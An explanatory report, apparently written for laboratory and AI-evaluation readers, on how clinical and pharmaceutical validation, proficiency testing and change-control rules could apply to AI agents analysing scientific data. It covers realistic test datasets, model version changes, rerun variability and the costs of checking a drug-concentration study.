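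A few errors in the answer key matter more when a test is short and has a pass mark. Suppose a site gets each sample right 95% of the time and must get at least four of the five right to pass. If the key is correct for all five samples, the site fails about 2% of the time. If the key is wrong for one sample, the site must get the other four right, and it fails about 19% of the time.

Laboratories have other ways to guard against wrong target values besides weighed amounts and reference methods. In the genetics programme, several reference laboratories analysed each sample before it went out. A laboratory investigating its own failure has to consider whether the test material was at fault. Testers of AI could copy that last step by rechecking the expected answer whenever several unrelated pipelines give the same "wrong" result.

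The 80% agreement rule would be a poor model because it would exclude any question that only the best pipeline gets right. It would be better to have experts work out the answer from the raw data, as suggested for the drug study's test files, with another expert to settle any disagreement.

### From prepared problems to laboratory data

Correct answers on clean problems may be weak evidence of how well an AI handles messy ones. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could work out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra. The agents received the instrument's raw files and the molecule's formula. One set of spectra came from a teaching collection of simple molecules with clean, well-separated peaks. The other came from 34 drug-like molecules from AstraZeneca,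 chosen to reflect realistic laboratory conditions, including impurities and noise.

| Agent | Correct first answer, teaching set | Correct first answer, drug-like set |
|---|---|---|
| Research team's agent with Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 20.6% |
| Research team's agent with GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 7.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 62.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.6% | 6.9% |
| Research team's agent with Qwen3.5-122B | 55.0% | 2.0% |

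The first two agents look equal on the teaching set, but on the drug-like set one gets more than twice as many answers right as the other. A laboratory that tested them only on the clean spectra would have no reason to prefer either.

The drug-like molecules are more complicated and have noisier data, so the study can't separate the effects of these two differences on the drop from about 80% to 20% or less. Graduate students' scores on both sets would have helped, since a similar drop in their scores would suggest that the molecules were the cause. The team had student scores only for a third set of 15 molecules, on which its best agent scored 71% and the students 67%.

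*CME-SpectrumBench* (2026) gives better evidence on the effect of noise alone. It uses synthetic spectra from condensed matter physics, so the testers could add noise and blurring while asking the same kinds of question. The models did worse as noise and blurring increased, and more elaborate prompting barely helped on the worst spectra. They did much better when they could write and run code, so the result may not fully apply to agents with tools.

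Real data also make scoring harder. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents converted eight neuroscience datasets into a standard format, then trained a decoder, a model that predicts behaviour or stimuli from brain activity. Every run finished, but on one measure the results matched the manual reference in 5 of 15 checks for one dataset and in all 15 for another. In one run, an agent averaged the recordings over intervals so long that much of the activity disappeared, yet its decoder scored higher than the reference.

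### What a realistic test dataset would contain

Extending commutability to datasets is an analogy with no standing in laboratory regulation. By that analogy, a test dataset is commutable if pipelines relate to one another on it as they do on real data. It would need the faults that real data have, because some pipelines handle them and others don't. These are invented examples for the drug study:

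| Feature of real data | Example | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged file | The recording of one sample stops before the drug's peak ends | The agent reports the partial peak as a low concentration |
| Missing label | Two samples in run 31 have no volunteer number | The agent guesses from the order of the list |
| Odd units | One run lists its standards in micrograms per millilitre | Every result is wrong by a factor of 1,000 |
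| Unclear request | "Leave out the bad standards" | The agent drops standards that met their limit |

Developers tend to remove such files when preparing a test, often for good reasons. In the spectral analysis study described earlier, a test using only the spectra the fixed script could handle would have included none of the work the agent was there to do.

Unclear requests are the hardest to include in a test. Phylo treated vague questions in BixBench as faults, such as one that didn't specify whether "benign" samples included those labelled "likely benign". That is reasonable if the answer key accepts only one answer, but scientists do send requests like this. The tester can keep the vague wording and change the key so that an agent passes if it asks which meaning is intended or reports both results, and fails if it picks one without saying so.

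Faults should be as common in the test as in routine work. If 2% of study files are damaged but 30% of test files are, the test will overrate a pipeline that is good at repairs. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of bioinformatics tasks, usefully adds controlled faults to see whether an agent can handle them.

### Checking the test against real data

A tester can check for commutability by running several different pipelines on both the test data and real data, then comparing how they rank. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement:

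ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pipelines and d is the difference between a pipeline's two ranks. A value of 1 means the order is identical. For the five NMR agents, only GPT-5.4 and Codex swap places, so ρ is 0.9. Two random rankings of five pipelines would agree at least that well about 4% of the time.

That result is fragile. The swap depends on fewer than two of the 34 molecules. The study also lists a specialised neural network that scored 50.3% on the teaching set, below all five agents, and 14.7% on the drug-like set, above four of them. Adding it lowers ρ to 0.37, although the two scores may come from differently trained versions of the network. Such a comparison should therefore use different kinds of pipelines, which for the drug study could include a conventional script and a chemist.

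Ranks also don't show how well the agents perform. The five agents kept almost the same order while their scores fell by 49 to 73 percentage points. A laboratory that wants to know whether a pipeline is good enough, not just which is best, needs the scores to match too.

Scoring pipelines on real data requires correct answers for real data, which the laboratory usually lacks. Miller and colleagues' band gets round this because it needs only the difference between two methods. Suppose the agent and the script both read 50 real study files, and the agent's results are on average 1% higher, with a standard deviation of 2%. The band for one further file is:

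1 ± 2.01 × 2 × √(1 + 1/50) = 1 ± 4.1

The difference on a commutable test file should therefore be between about −3% and +5%. If the agent's result on a test file is 9% higher than the script's, something in that file affects the agent or the script in a way that real files don't.

The tester should also compare the whole pattern of differences between the agent and the script. Suppose the agent reads 30% of the real files 20% higher than the script because those files contain the breakdown product, but the two agree on every test file. The test files then lack something that the volunteers' blood contains. No single test file would look suspicious, and the band would be so wide that nearly any result would fall inside it. If the agent and the script both include the neighbouring bump, they will agree on every file, and only the chemist's reading can expose the mistake.

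## When does a change to the pipeline require new testing?

Even a realistic test shows only how a pipeline performed that day. The result remains good evidence as long as the pipeline stays the same, so laboratories have rules about what to retest when a method changes.

### How laboratories decide what to repeat

Under ICH's Q2(R2), revalidation can be partial or full, depending on which performance characteristics the change affects. For example, a laboratory that wants to measure smaller amounts than before has to test accuracy and precision at the new low end, but it already has evidence for the rest of the range.

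The EMA edition of Q14 bases the amount of testing on the extent of the change. If the new method works on a different physical or chemical principle, the laboratory validates it in full and usually compares its results with the old method's. If the principle stays the same, the laboratory retests only what the change affects. Riskier changes need deeper studies, but a laboratory that understands its method well can justify a smaller study.

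In drug-concentration studies, ICH's M10 guideline calls the smaller round of testing partial validation. Typical triggers are a new detection system, a smaller blood sample (as in a study of children) or a different anticoagulant in the tubes. The work ranges from a single run testing accuracy and precision to a nearly full validation, and the results must meet the full-validation criteria. A new drug requires full validation.

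Moving an unchanged method to another site also counts as a change. Unless there is a good reason not to, the receiving laboratory repeats some or all of the validation, or both laboratories analyse the same samples and compare results. Two sites can avoid a separate transfer study by validating the method together from the start. If both then supply results to the same study, M10 also requires cross validation, preferably before either analyses a study sample.

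### A small change and a large one

EMA's text illustrates the rules with an invented drug, sakuratinib, that may contain six unwanted stereoisomers (molecules with the same atoms and bonds, arranged differently in space). The laboratory separates them by liquid chromatography with the column at 30°C. The results count only if the system suitability test passes, which requires, among other things, a clear gap between the drug's peak and that of one critical impurity.

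Changing the column temperature is minor because the company has already studied how temperature affects the separation, and the suitability test would fail if the separation were lost. The company can therefore make the change without notifying regulators, though it should still consider whether anything needs retesting.

Years later, the company wants to switch to supercritical fluid chromatography, which is more environmentally friendly. This is a major change, so the company assesses the risks, validates the new method and compares the two methods on representative samples and reference materials. The new method must meet the accuracy, precision and specificity criteria that the company set for the old one.

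An AI agent could also take a suitability test before each run in the drug study by reading three fresh files, including one with the breakdown product and one with a calibration standard that it must drop. The test would catch a crude change overnight, before the agent touched any study data, but it wouldn't justify skipping revalidation. The company in the example knows what temperature affects and tests exactly that, whereas nobody knows what else might have changed in a new model that reads three files correctly.

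### Changes that nobody at the site makes

Laboratory staff usually know when they have changed a chemical method. A site that rents an AI model may not know that its pipeline has changed, because other companies control several parts of it:

- The model can change behind an unchanged name. According to Intertwine's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of its standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before it retired them.
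- Default settings can change. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI made context compaction, which condenses the record of a long session, run in the background by default. This could affect how much an agent retains from early in a session.
- The tools can change. The same company now lets developers replace an agent's tools during a session, so the peak-finding software could differ between two samples in one run.
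- The maker can retire the version. Requests to a retired model fail, so the site has to switch.

Providers can also remove settings. Laboratories often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero to make results more repeatable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed this setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. A request that includes it returns an error, so a laboratory whose validated procedure specifies temperature zero would have to amend the procedure.

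Vendors can also withdraw the tools used for testing. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its evaluation service and its store of reusable prompts. A laboratory that kept its validation tests and instructions there would have to move them.

A site can guard against some of this by specifying a dated model version, where one exists, and logging the version, settings and tools with every run. A short script can reject any run whose log differs from the validated set-up. The script can't detect a change that the supplier doesn't report, which is one reason to keep the hidden QC files.

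### How much results vary

Reruns can disagree even when nothing has changed. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write code to combine 12 years of government appointment records from New Brunswick, calculate how often departments reappointed people, and fit a regression. They ran each combination of model, instructions and temperature ten times, for 480 runs in total.

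Some identical runs produced different estimates even at temperature zero. The regression slopes varied in size and sign, although most runs agreed with a human analyst that there was no significant relationship. Much of the variation came from data preparation, because the instructions didn't fully specify how to sort records or treat missing values. The models couldn't run and correct their code, so agents that can do so might behave differently.

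Agents also vary in their estimates. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents that tested six hypotheses on the same stock-trading data. For four of the hypotheses, the interquartile range of the estimates was more than three times the median agent's standard error. A reader of only one agent's report would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty. A single analytical choice explained up to 95% of the variation, which suggests a laboratory can remove much of it by specifying that choice in the instructions.

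Other tasks show less variation. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent wrote 30 research plans from the same description of an experiment, and the plans shared a core of models and analysis steps. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) reports three runs each for four models, all now old. Their main scores were largely stable. In a task-by-task check of two of the models, most consistency scores didn't change and the rest stayed within 10%. Measuring drug peaks is probably closer to these tasks than to the stock-trading study, because M10 leaves the agent few choices.

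Changing the model or the instructions can make more difference than rerunning the same set-up. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses of three datasets with four models and had an AI auditor screen each one for validity. Under neutral instructions, the auditor rejected 5% of the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same maker.

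The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the most leading instructions than with the most sceptical ones. But the leading instructions openly encouraged the agent to look for a supporting result. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so an ordinary edit to the instructions probably has a much smaller effect.

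None of these studies followed one pipeline through an upgrade from one model version to the next, which is the comparison a laboratory most needs. A laboratory would have to make it for itself, and the scatter between reruns limits what it can see. If it runs the old and the new version n times each, and both have the same standard deviation, the smallest difference in averages that would be significant at the 5% level is:

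smallest significant difference = t × SD × √(2/n)

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports measured standard deviations (SD) for software that removes patients' identities from clinical notes. Over five identical trials, a pipeline of cooperating agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had an SD of 0.018 on an accuracy score from 0 to 1. A single pass by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an SD of 0.002. With five runs of each version, the critical t value is 2.306, so an upgrade would have to change the agents' average score by about 0.026 to be detectable, compared with 0.003 for the single pass.

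Rerunning the drug study's 20 accuracy files would be a more sensitive test. If reruns scattered by 2%, this test would detect an average shift of about 1.3% at any one concentration.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer that expects to change its device's software can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again each time.

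The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. A plan can include both manual updates and updates the software makes automatically.

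FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans for AI. It dates from August 2025 and replaced a version from December 2024. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the guidance explains which changes still need a new application. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), covers devices in general.

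These plans would not normally cover the drug study, because a pipeline that measures concentrations for a trial isn't a medical device. The analogy is also imperfect because a device maker usually decides when its model changes, but a laboratory that rents a model doesn't. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes the advice that a plan include only a limited number of modifications, and a plan that covered "whatever model comes next" would probably be too vague.

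A laboratory could still write the equivalent of the modification protocol, listing the tests that any new version must pass and the limits for each. EMA's Q14 text describes a similar protocol for drug quality methods, in which a company sets the requirements for a future change in advance and can then report the change with less regulatory scrutiny. Setting the limits early is especially useful here, because a laboratory whose old model is about to stop working has a strong incentive to decide that the new one is good enough.

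### A change table for the drug study

This table applies the laboratory rules to the agent, using the invented 200-trial validation design from earlier. No regulator has approved it.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Trials | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | All of them, with the old and new versions as the two versions in the intermediate precision trials | 200 | The model decides where peaks end and which standards to drop, so any part of the analysis may have changed |
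| Edited instructions | Accuracy and specificity, plus repeatability if the edit gives the agent more discretion | 80 or 140 | An edit that fixes one mistake can cause another |
| New instrument file format | Accuracy, with each of the 20 files saved in both formats | 40 | The peaks are the same, but the software may misread units, sample names or decimals |
| New drug | Accuracy and specificity | 80 | The new drug has its own breakdown products and neighbouring peaks |

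Changing the model version is more like switching chromatography technique than adjusting the column temperature. A new drug needs fewer trials because the variation between the agent's reruns probably depends little on which drug it measures, but M10 would still require full validation of the chemical method.

Edits to instructions are the hardest changes to grade. Under Q14, a company can show that a method works across a range of settings and then change the settings within that range without notifying regulators. If a separation works at 28°C and 32°C, it almost certainly works at 30°C. Showing that three wordings of an instruction work doesn't give the same assurance about a fourth, because the fourth doesn't lie between them on any scale.

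If the model version changed after run 30, half of the study's 3,000 results would come from one method and half from another. By analogy with M10, the laboratory would need a cross validation, and for a bioequivalence study M10 strongly discourages using two methods. An AI site could more simply reanalyse the raw output of the first 30 runs with the new version. It should commit to this rule before the study starts, or it could keep whichever set of results it preferred.

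### How long a validation lasts

If suppliers replace their models every few months, a laboratory may spend much of a version's life validating it. Suppliers' published dates show how serious this problem is. The table uses invented durations for a full validation, from making the test files to signing the report. It assumes eight weeks, or two if the laboratory already has unused files and an approved protocol.

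| Model and period | Days available | Share spent on an 8-week validation | Share spent on a 2-week validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new Claude Opus until the next one, February to September 2026 | 57 on average | 98% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 on T-Systems' platform, to 30 November 2026 | 129 at most | 43% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 to August 2026 | 365 | 15% | 4% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 to December 2026 | 491 | 11% | 3% |

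The periods for Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 start from the dates in the models' names. For the newer Opus models, Anthropic lists earliest retirement dates that appear to fall exactly a year after release. If so, versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 came out 42 to 70 days apart.

The worry is therefore justified for a laboratory that adopts every new version, but much less so for one that keeps a version until the supplier retires it. Suppliers generally keep a model available for a year or more. Google Cloud, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and promised not to retire it before 16 October 2026. If a model is available for only a year, a laboratory that adopts it six months after release has six months left, and an eight-week validation could take almost a third of that time.

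A model's retirement date can also depend on the platform. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists Claude Opus 5 as ending on 30 November 2026, but Anthropic will keep it on its own platform until at least July 2027. A laboratory should check the dates for the service it uses.

The notice period before a model is retired limits a laboratory more than the model's lifetime does. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, so a laboratory that waited for the announcement and then spent eight weeks validating the replacement could finish only four days before the old model stopped. It would also have to compare the two versions while the old one was still available. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but only about two weeks for some preview models.

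A five-year drug programme would span four or five model versions, even if the laboratory kept each one as long as possible. M10 requires cross validation when a company combines results from different methods across studies to support decisions about safety, efficacy or labelling. The laboratory would benefit from keeping the raw output of every study, so that a later version can read the earlier files.

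A laboratory can also try to keep a model for longer. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date, and a laboratory can keep a model with published parameters indefinitely by running it on its own computers. No supplier can retire the frozen script either, but the laboratory would still have to retest it for a new drug or file format.

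## What the testing costs and how much error it catches

Known-answer samples and retests after a change both cost money and staff time. The best official figures are the CMS and CDC cost estimates for the 2022 revision of the CLIA rules. The agencies expected laboratories to pay between $26 million and $94 million in total, in 2020 dollars, or an average of $695 to $2,511 per laboratory. These estimates cover only what the revision changed, mainly new PT for tests that the federal list had left out.

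### What laboratories pay

The agencies took the 2020 catalogue prices of eight PT programmes. They used the average fee on the national schedule for running the same test on a patient to estimate the laboratory's own cost per sample, and added this to the sample's price. They then multiplied the total by 15 samples a year and by the number of laboratories that would have to start PT.

Nobody knew that number well. The largest item, for laboratories that the College of American Pathologists (CAP) doesn't accredit and that hadn't enrolled in any other programme, ranges from $7.0 million to $58.7 million. That range accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the low and high totals.

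Paperwork was the other big cost. The agencies assumed that each of 35,967 laboratories would need four to eight hours to read the new rules and update its procedures and software, at $93.82 an hour including overheads. That comes to between $13.5 million and $27.0 million, and the lower figure is about half of the low estimate of the rule's total cost. The agencies included this cost in the final rule's estimate after several commenters said that the proposed rule's estimate was too low, especially for the administrative burden.

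*Use and Perceived Value of Proficiency Testing In the Clinical Laboratory* (2012), a CDC-funded report from the Association of Public Health Laboratories, draws on seven focus groups with 60 people who supervise proficiency testing (PT). Their top administrative complaints were programme fees and staff time. Programmes sell tests in bundles, so a laboratory may have to buy a whole panel to get the test for one substance. Some participants from small laboratories said PT can take time away from patients' samples when they are short of staff.

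Most of the 60 still thought the benefits outweighed the staff time. One, from a doctor's office, pointed out that a laboratory could lose more in a week on a test it can't bill for than it spends in a year on PT for that substance. This explains why laboratories pay to keep their certificates, but it is little evidence about the accuracy of their tests.

Most prices for method validation are quoted privately, so a rough figure has to be estimated from hours worked. At the agencies' hourly rate, one scientist working full time would cost about $30,000 for the eight weeks assumed in the earlier discussion of model lifetimes, or about $7,500 for two weeks. Neither figure includes materials or instrument time.

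The share of a laboratory's measurements that are controls depends mostly on how busy the laboratory is. In a clinical laboratory that runs two glucose controls a day, controls make up 0.4% of glucose measurements if it tests 500 patients a day and 17% if it tests ten. In the drug study, checks made up 1,352 of the 4,352 measurements, or 31%, because every run of 50 samples needs its own calibration standards and QC samples.

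### What blind testing costs in Houston

Hundl and colleagues published what the Houston Forensic Science Center spent on supplies for its disguised cases, alongside what it paid outside providers for ordinary proficiency tests. These are the yearly totals across all its disciplines:

| Year | Supplies for blind cases | Bought-in proficiency tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $16,000 | $24,700 |
| 2016 | $122 | $28,343 |
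| 2017 | $25,066 | $29,324 |
| 2018 | $30,019 | $28,007 |

Toxicology accounts for 87% of the spending on blind cases, because the centre has to buy blood with a certified alcohol concentration. The first 400 tubes cost about $16,000 and lasted through 2016. Firearms cases cost nothing extra, since staff fired the test bullets themselves. For drug cases, the centre first bought pure reference drugs, which were a significant expense, but the cases cost almost nothing once the police supplied street drugs.

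The price of a blind sample therefore depends on who has to establish the correct answer. When the centre made its own evidence, it knew the answer at no extra cost, but a blood alcohol sample needs a certificate from someone who has measured its concentration carefully.

Labour probably costs far more than the supplies. Five people in the Quality Division share the work, though one does most of it. Hundl and colleagues suggest at least two full-time staff for a programme like theirs but don't report staff costs. At the $54.72 an hour that CMS and CDC assume for a laboratory technologist, including overheads, two people would cost about $228,000 a year. The centre was aiming for about 850 blind cases a year in 2018, so each would cost about $270 in labour and $35 in supplies. Salaries in Houston may differ, but they would have to be far lower for labour to cost less than supplies.

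### How often a weak laboratory passes

A laboratory passes a CLIA event if at least four of its five results fall within the acceptance limits. Suppose each result is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of passing is the chance of five acceptable results plus the chance of exactly four:

P(pass) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

A laboratory that is right 90% of the time passes 92% of events (0.590 + 0.328), while one that is right 80% of the time passes 74% (0.328 + 0.410).

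CMS can act when a laboratory fails two events in a row or two out of three. If f is the chance of failing one event, the chance of failing at least two of the year's three is:

P(two or more failures) = 3f²(1 − f) + f³

For a laboratory that is right 80% of the time, f is 0.263 and the chance of failing at least twice in a year is 17%.

The rule applies to any three consecutive events, so the laboratory remains at risk every year. The last column below gives the average time before its performance counts as unsuccessful if it never improves.

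| Results within the limits | Chance of passing one event | Chance of failing at least two of three | Average time to "unsuccessful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 91% | 10 months |
| 70% | 53% | 46% | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 74% | 17% | 4 years |
| 90% | 92% | 1.9% | 30 years |
| 95% | 98% | 0.2% | 345 years |

The scheme quickly catches a laboratory that is wrong half the time but almost never catches one that is wrong one time in twenty. This is partly deliberate, because a pass mark strict enough to catch the second laboratory would also fail many good ones by chance.

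Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a laboratory's instrument is badly calibrated on one day in twenty, and every result that day is wrong. The laboratory still gets 95% of its results right, but it fails 5% of PT events, compared with about 2% if its errors were independent. Its chance of failing two events in a year rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, so PT is still a poor way to find the calibration fault, which daily controls would find on the first bad day.

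### Why five samples three times a year

US clinical laboratories have three proficiency testing events a year partly because federal officials overestimated how many laboratories would take part. According to Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, officials expected programmes to serve up to 600,000 laboratories and thought quarterly testing would be too expensive, so they cut the events from four a year to three and raised the number of samples in each. When the review appeared, about 30,000 laboratories were taking part and the schedule hadn't changed.

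In 2022 CMS and CDC considered reducing proficiency testing from three events a year to two, but kept three. Although two events would have been cheaper, identifying a poor laboratory would have taken at least twelve months instead of eight.

Testing the same 15 samples one at a time, evenly spaced through the year, would catch some faults sooner than testing them in three events four months apart. If a fault makes every result wrong, the average wait until the next test is two months with three events and 12 days with single samples. If a fault spoils only one result in five, the gain is small because the laboratory has to wait for a sample that happens to go wrong. The average wait until the first wrong result is then 3.9 months with three events and 3.6 months with single samples.

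Peterson and colleagues describe European schemes that send a few samples as often as once a month. One saves on shipping by posting eight samples in January for the laboratory to analyse over the year. Data files for an AI pipeline cost almost nothing to send, so a testing programme for AI has little reason to copy the American schedule.

### How many clean results it takes

Passing every test is weaker evidence than it looks when the tests are few. To rule out an error rate of q with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean results, n, to bring the chance of a clean record, (1 − q)ⁿ, down to 5%:

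n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

For an error rate of 5% this gives 58.4, so the laboratory needs 59 faultless samples. For 1% it needs 299.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | Samples needed if one is wrong | Time for the clean samples at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 4 years |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 20 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 200 years |

Requiring a clean record can also fail good laboratories. A laboratory with a true error rate of 1%, which most users would be happy with, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 samples without a mistake. A tester who wants to pass good laboratories as well as fail bad ones needs to use more samples and allow a few errors.

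The M10 scheme gathers evidence much faster. With eight hidden QC samples in each run of the drug study, the agent reaches its 59th hidden sample in the eighth run and its 299th in the 38th. However, the samples in a run share a calibration line, so a mistake in the line affects all eight. For such mistakes, each run counts as only one test, and the study would be over by the time it had 60 clean runs, which are just enough to rule out a fault in 5% of runs.

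### Does proficiency testing make laboratories better?

The arithmetic shows how well PT detects poor work under simple assumptions, but not whether PT reduces the errors that reach patients. CDC asked a working group of thirteen people to look into that. Several were senior staff of organisations that run PT programmes, so they had reason to find in its favour. Yet Peterson and colleagues, who wrote up the group's work, found no study clearly showing that taking part in PT reduces errors in routine testing of patients' samples. They add that nobody had looked for such evidence systematically, despite years of PT and the cost of running it.

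Scores on the tests had improved, which Peterson and colleagues attribute to several causes. Laboratories corrected faulty methods, bought more accurate equipment and trained their staff better, which should also help patients. But staff also grew used to the forms, the programmes improved their materials, and some of the weakest laboratories stopped offering the tests they kept failing. Those changes raise the average score without making any laboratory more accurate.

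The most concrete evidence comes from laboratories' investigations of their failures. In a CAP study that the review cites, directors looked into repeated unacceptable results. They found and corrected a technical fault, such as one in the instruments or method, in half of the investigations, and blamed the test's materials or format in only 4.4%. Another study traced part of the problem to routine quality control. More than half of its laboratories allowed a larger error in their daily checks than the manufacturer recommended, which would have let instrument drift go unnoticed.

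A 1994 study from Wisconsin, also in the review, found that laboratories did better after an unsatisfactory result. This is limited evidence that testing improves laboratories, because one that fails by bad luck will usually pass the next time even if it changes nothing. For example, the laboratory in the table that is right 90% of the time has a 92% chance of passing any event, including one that follows a failure.

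Westgard (2008), in *The Quality of Proficiency Testing*, is sceptical of PT. He is not against checking laboratories' work, since his company sells them quality-control training and tools. He compares rising PT scores to the rise in American college-entrance exam scores as students got better at preparing. He also quotes figures from the 2006 GAO audit. Across all laboratories, the share with no PT failures rose from about 88% in 1998 to about 93% in 2003. But among laboratories that CAP inspects, which are mostly in hospitals, the share with failures rose from 4.1% in 1999 to 6.8% in 2003.

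GAO suspected that some of the overall improvement came from problem laboratories leaving the system. Those laboratories may have kept testing patients, because US law exempts the simplest tests from PT and routine inspection. Westgard reports that about 157,000 of some 193,000 registered laboratories did only those tests or simple microscopy. If PT pushes a weak laboratory into exempt work, its scores drop out of the record even though its patients are no safer.

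The evidence had changed little by 2022. One commenter on the new CLIA rule complained that nobody had documented the benefit of PT in reducing errors. CMS and CDC agreed that its value is difficult to quantify, put no figure on the rule's benefits, and called PT a "useful adjunct" for identifying poorly performing laboratories. MacKenzie (2025), writing from inside a British organisation that runs such tests, still raises the question in *Are the benefits of External Quality Assessment recognized beyond the echo chamber?*

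Peterson and colleagues recommended following the same laboratories for years and comparing their proficiency testing (PT) results with their routine work on patients. This would separate laboratories that improved from those that dropped out. The New York inspections of cholesterol and theophylline testing made part of that comparison, and for theophylline, poor PT results were associated with poor routine work. That supports PT as a way of finding bad laboratories. The argument that PT improves the other laboratories relies on plausible mechanisms and on the investigations that follow failures.

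The same comparison would be easier for AI pipelines. A researcher could use the stored raw output to remeasure a sample of routine work from 50 sites, half of them in a testing programme, and count the errors in each group.

### Blind samples for drivers and pilots

In US workplace drug testing, HHS guidelines require federal agencies to send their drug-testing laboratories blind samples amounting to at least 3% of their employees' specimens, up to 400 a year. The Department of Transportation, whose rules cover truck drivers, pilots and other transport workers, required 1% from large employers until January 2018. It dropped the requirement mainly to reduce the burden on employers. The laboratories still had to pass HHS inspections and proficiency tests.

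Small sample sizes help to explain why an employer might not miss blind testing. A company that sent 5,000 specimens a year would have included 50 blind ones. If the laboratory got all 50 right, the company could rule out only error rates above about 6%, and a laboratory with an error rate that high would probably have failed HHS's tests already. Blind samples become informative when somebody pools the results from many senders. They also check steps that an open test skips, such as labelling and shipping, and the transport employers lost that check.

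An AI site would face a similar problem if it made its own blind files for a single small study. A programme that placed blind files at many sites and pooled the results by model could provide much more information, provided it also recorded each site's instructions and tools.

### A budget for the drug study

The budget below estimates the cost of the three schemes from earlier sections for the study of 3,000 blood samples. All the hours are assumptions. The budget uses $100 for an hour of an expert's time, close to the $93.82 in the CLIA estimate, and $20 for the materials and instrument time needed to make and measure one extra sample.

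The computing cost depends on how much text the agent reads and writes, measured in fragments called tokens. If the agent reads a million tokens and writes 40,000 to analyse one run, and the model's maker charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each analysis costs $6 and analysing all 60 study runs costs $360.

The outside testing study lasts six months, with ten sites sharing one event a month. Each event uses one file with eight calibration standards and five samples. Experts spend 40 hours per event making the file and agreeing on the answers, or four hours per site. The site also spends three hours per event on paperwork and 20 hours investigating one failed event during the study.

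The laboratory runs the 200 trials described earlier for validation before use. It makes 20 accuracy files in the laboratory, which take four hours each. It uses recorded data to build 30 pairs of specificity files on the computer, which take two hours a pair, and 24 altered files for robustness, which take half an hour each. The protocol and report take 60 hours, and investigating failures takes 30.

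To check all 64 runs, the laboratory adds two QC samples containing the breakdown product to each. Preparing that material takes 16 hours, and writing and testing the conventional script takes 40 hours. A chemist spends 20 hours reading 200 study files blind, at six minutes each. Paperwork takes 16 hours. Six suspicious runs each need five hours of investigation and a second analysis by the agent.

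| Cost | Outside testing | Validation before use | Checks in every run | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the test data and trustworthy answers | $2,556 | $20,400 | $10,160 | $33,116 |
| Paperwork | $1,800 | $6,000 | $1,600 | $9,400 |
| Investigating failures | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Computing | $36 | $1,200 | $60 | $1,296 |
| Total | $6,392 | $30,600 | $14,820 | $51,812 |

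Making the answers is the largest cost in every column, at 64% of the total. Computing is 2.5%. The first row includes the script and the chemist's reading because both supply a second answer to compare with the agent's.

The table leaves out 1,224 ordinary measurements (calibration standards, QC samples and repeats), most of which M10 would require anyway. At $20 each, they would add $24,480, and the checks in every run would then cost more than the validation.

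### What moves the total

Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of how far the result can be trusted:

| Changed assumption | Total | Share for making answers | Share for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $51,800 | 64% | 3% |
| Each analysis costs $60 instead of $6 | $63,500 | 52% | 20% |
| Experts make the answers in half the hours | $39,200 | 52% | 3% |
| The site builds its outside tests alone, not with nine others | $74,800 | 75% | 2% |
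| The agent fails validation once and needs new accuracy and specificity files | $71,500 | 73% | 2% |
| Investigations take three times as long | $67,800 | 49% | 2% |
| An expert's hour costs $55 | $32,600 | 67% | 4% |

Making the answers remains the largest cost in every row. Computing would match it only if each analysis cost about $153, roughly 25 times the assumed price. That could happen with an agent that works for many hours on each run, but it seems unlikely for peak measurement.

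A plan can easily omit the cost of a failed validation. If validation fails, the laboratory needs new files, which cost $19,200 in expert time and measurements and $480 in computing. A cautious laboratory would build a spare set at the start, if only to avoid the temptation to reuse the old one as a deadline approaches.

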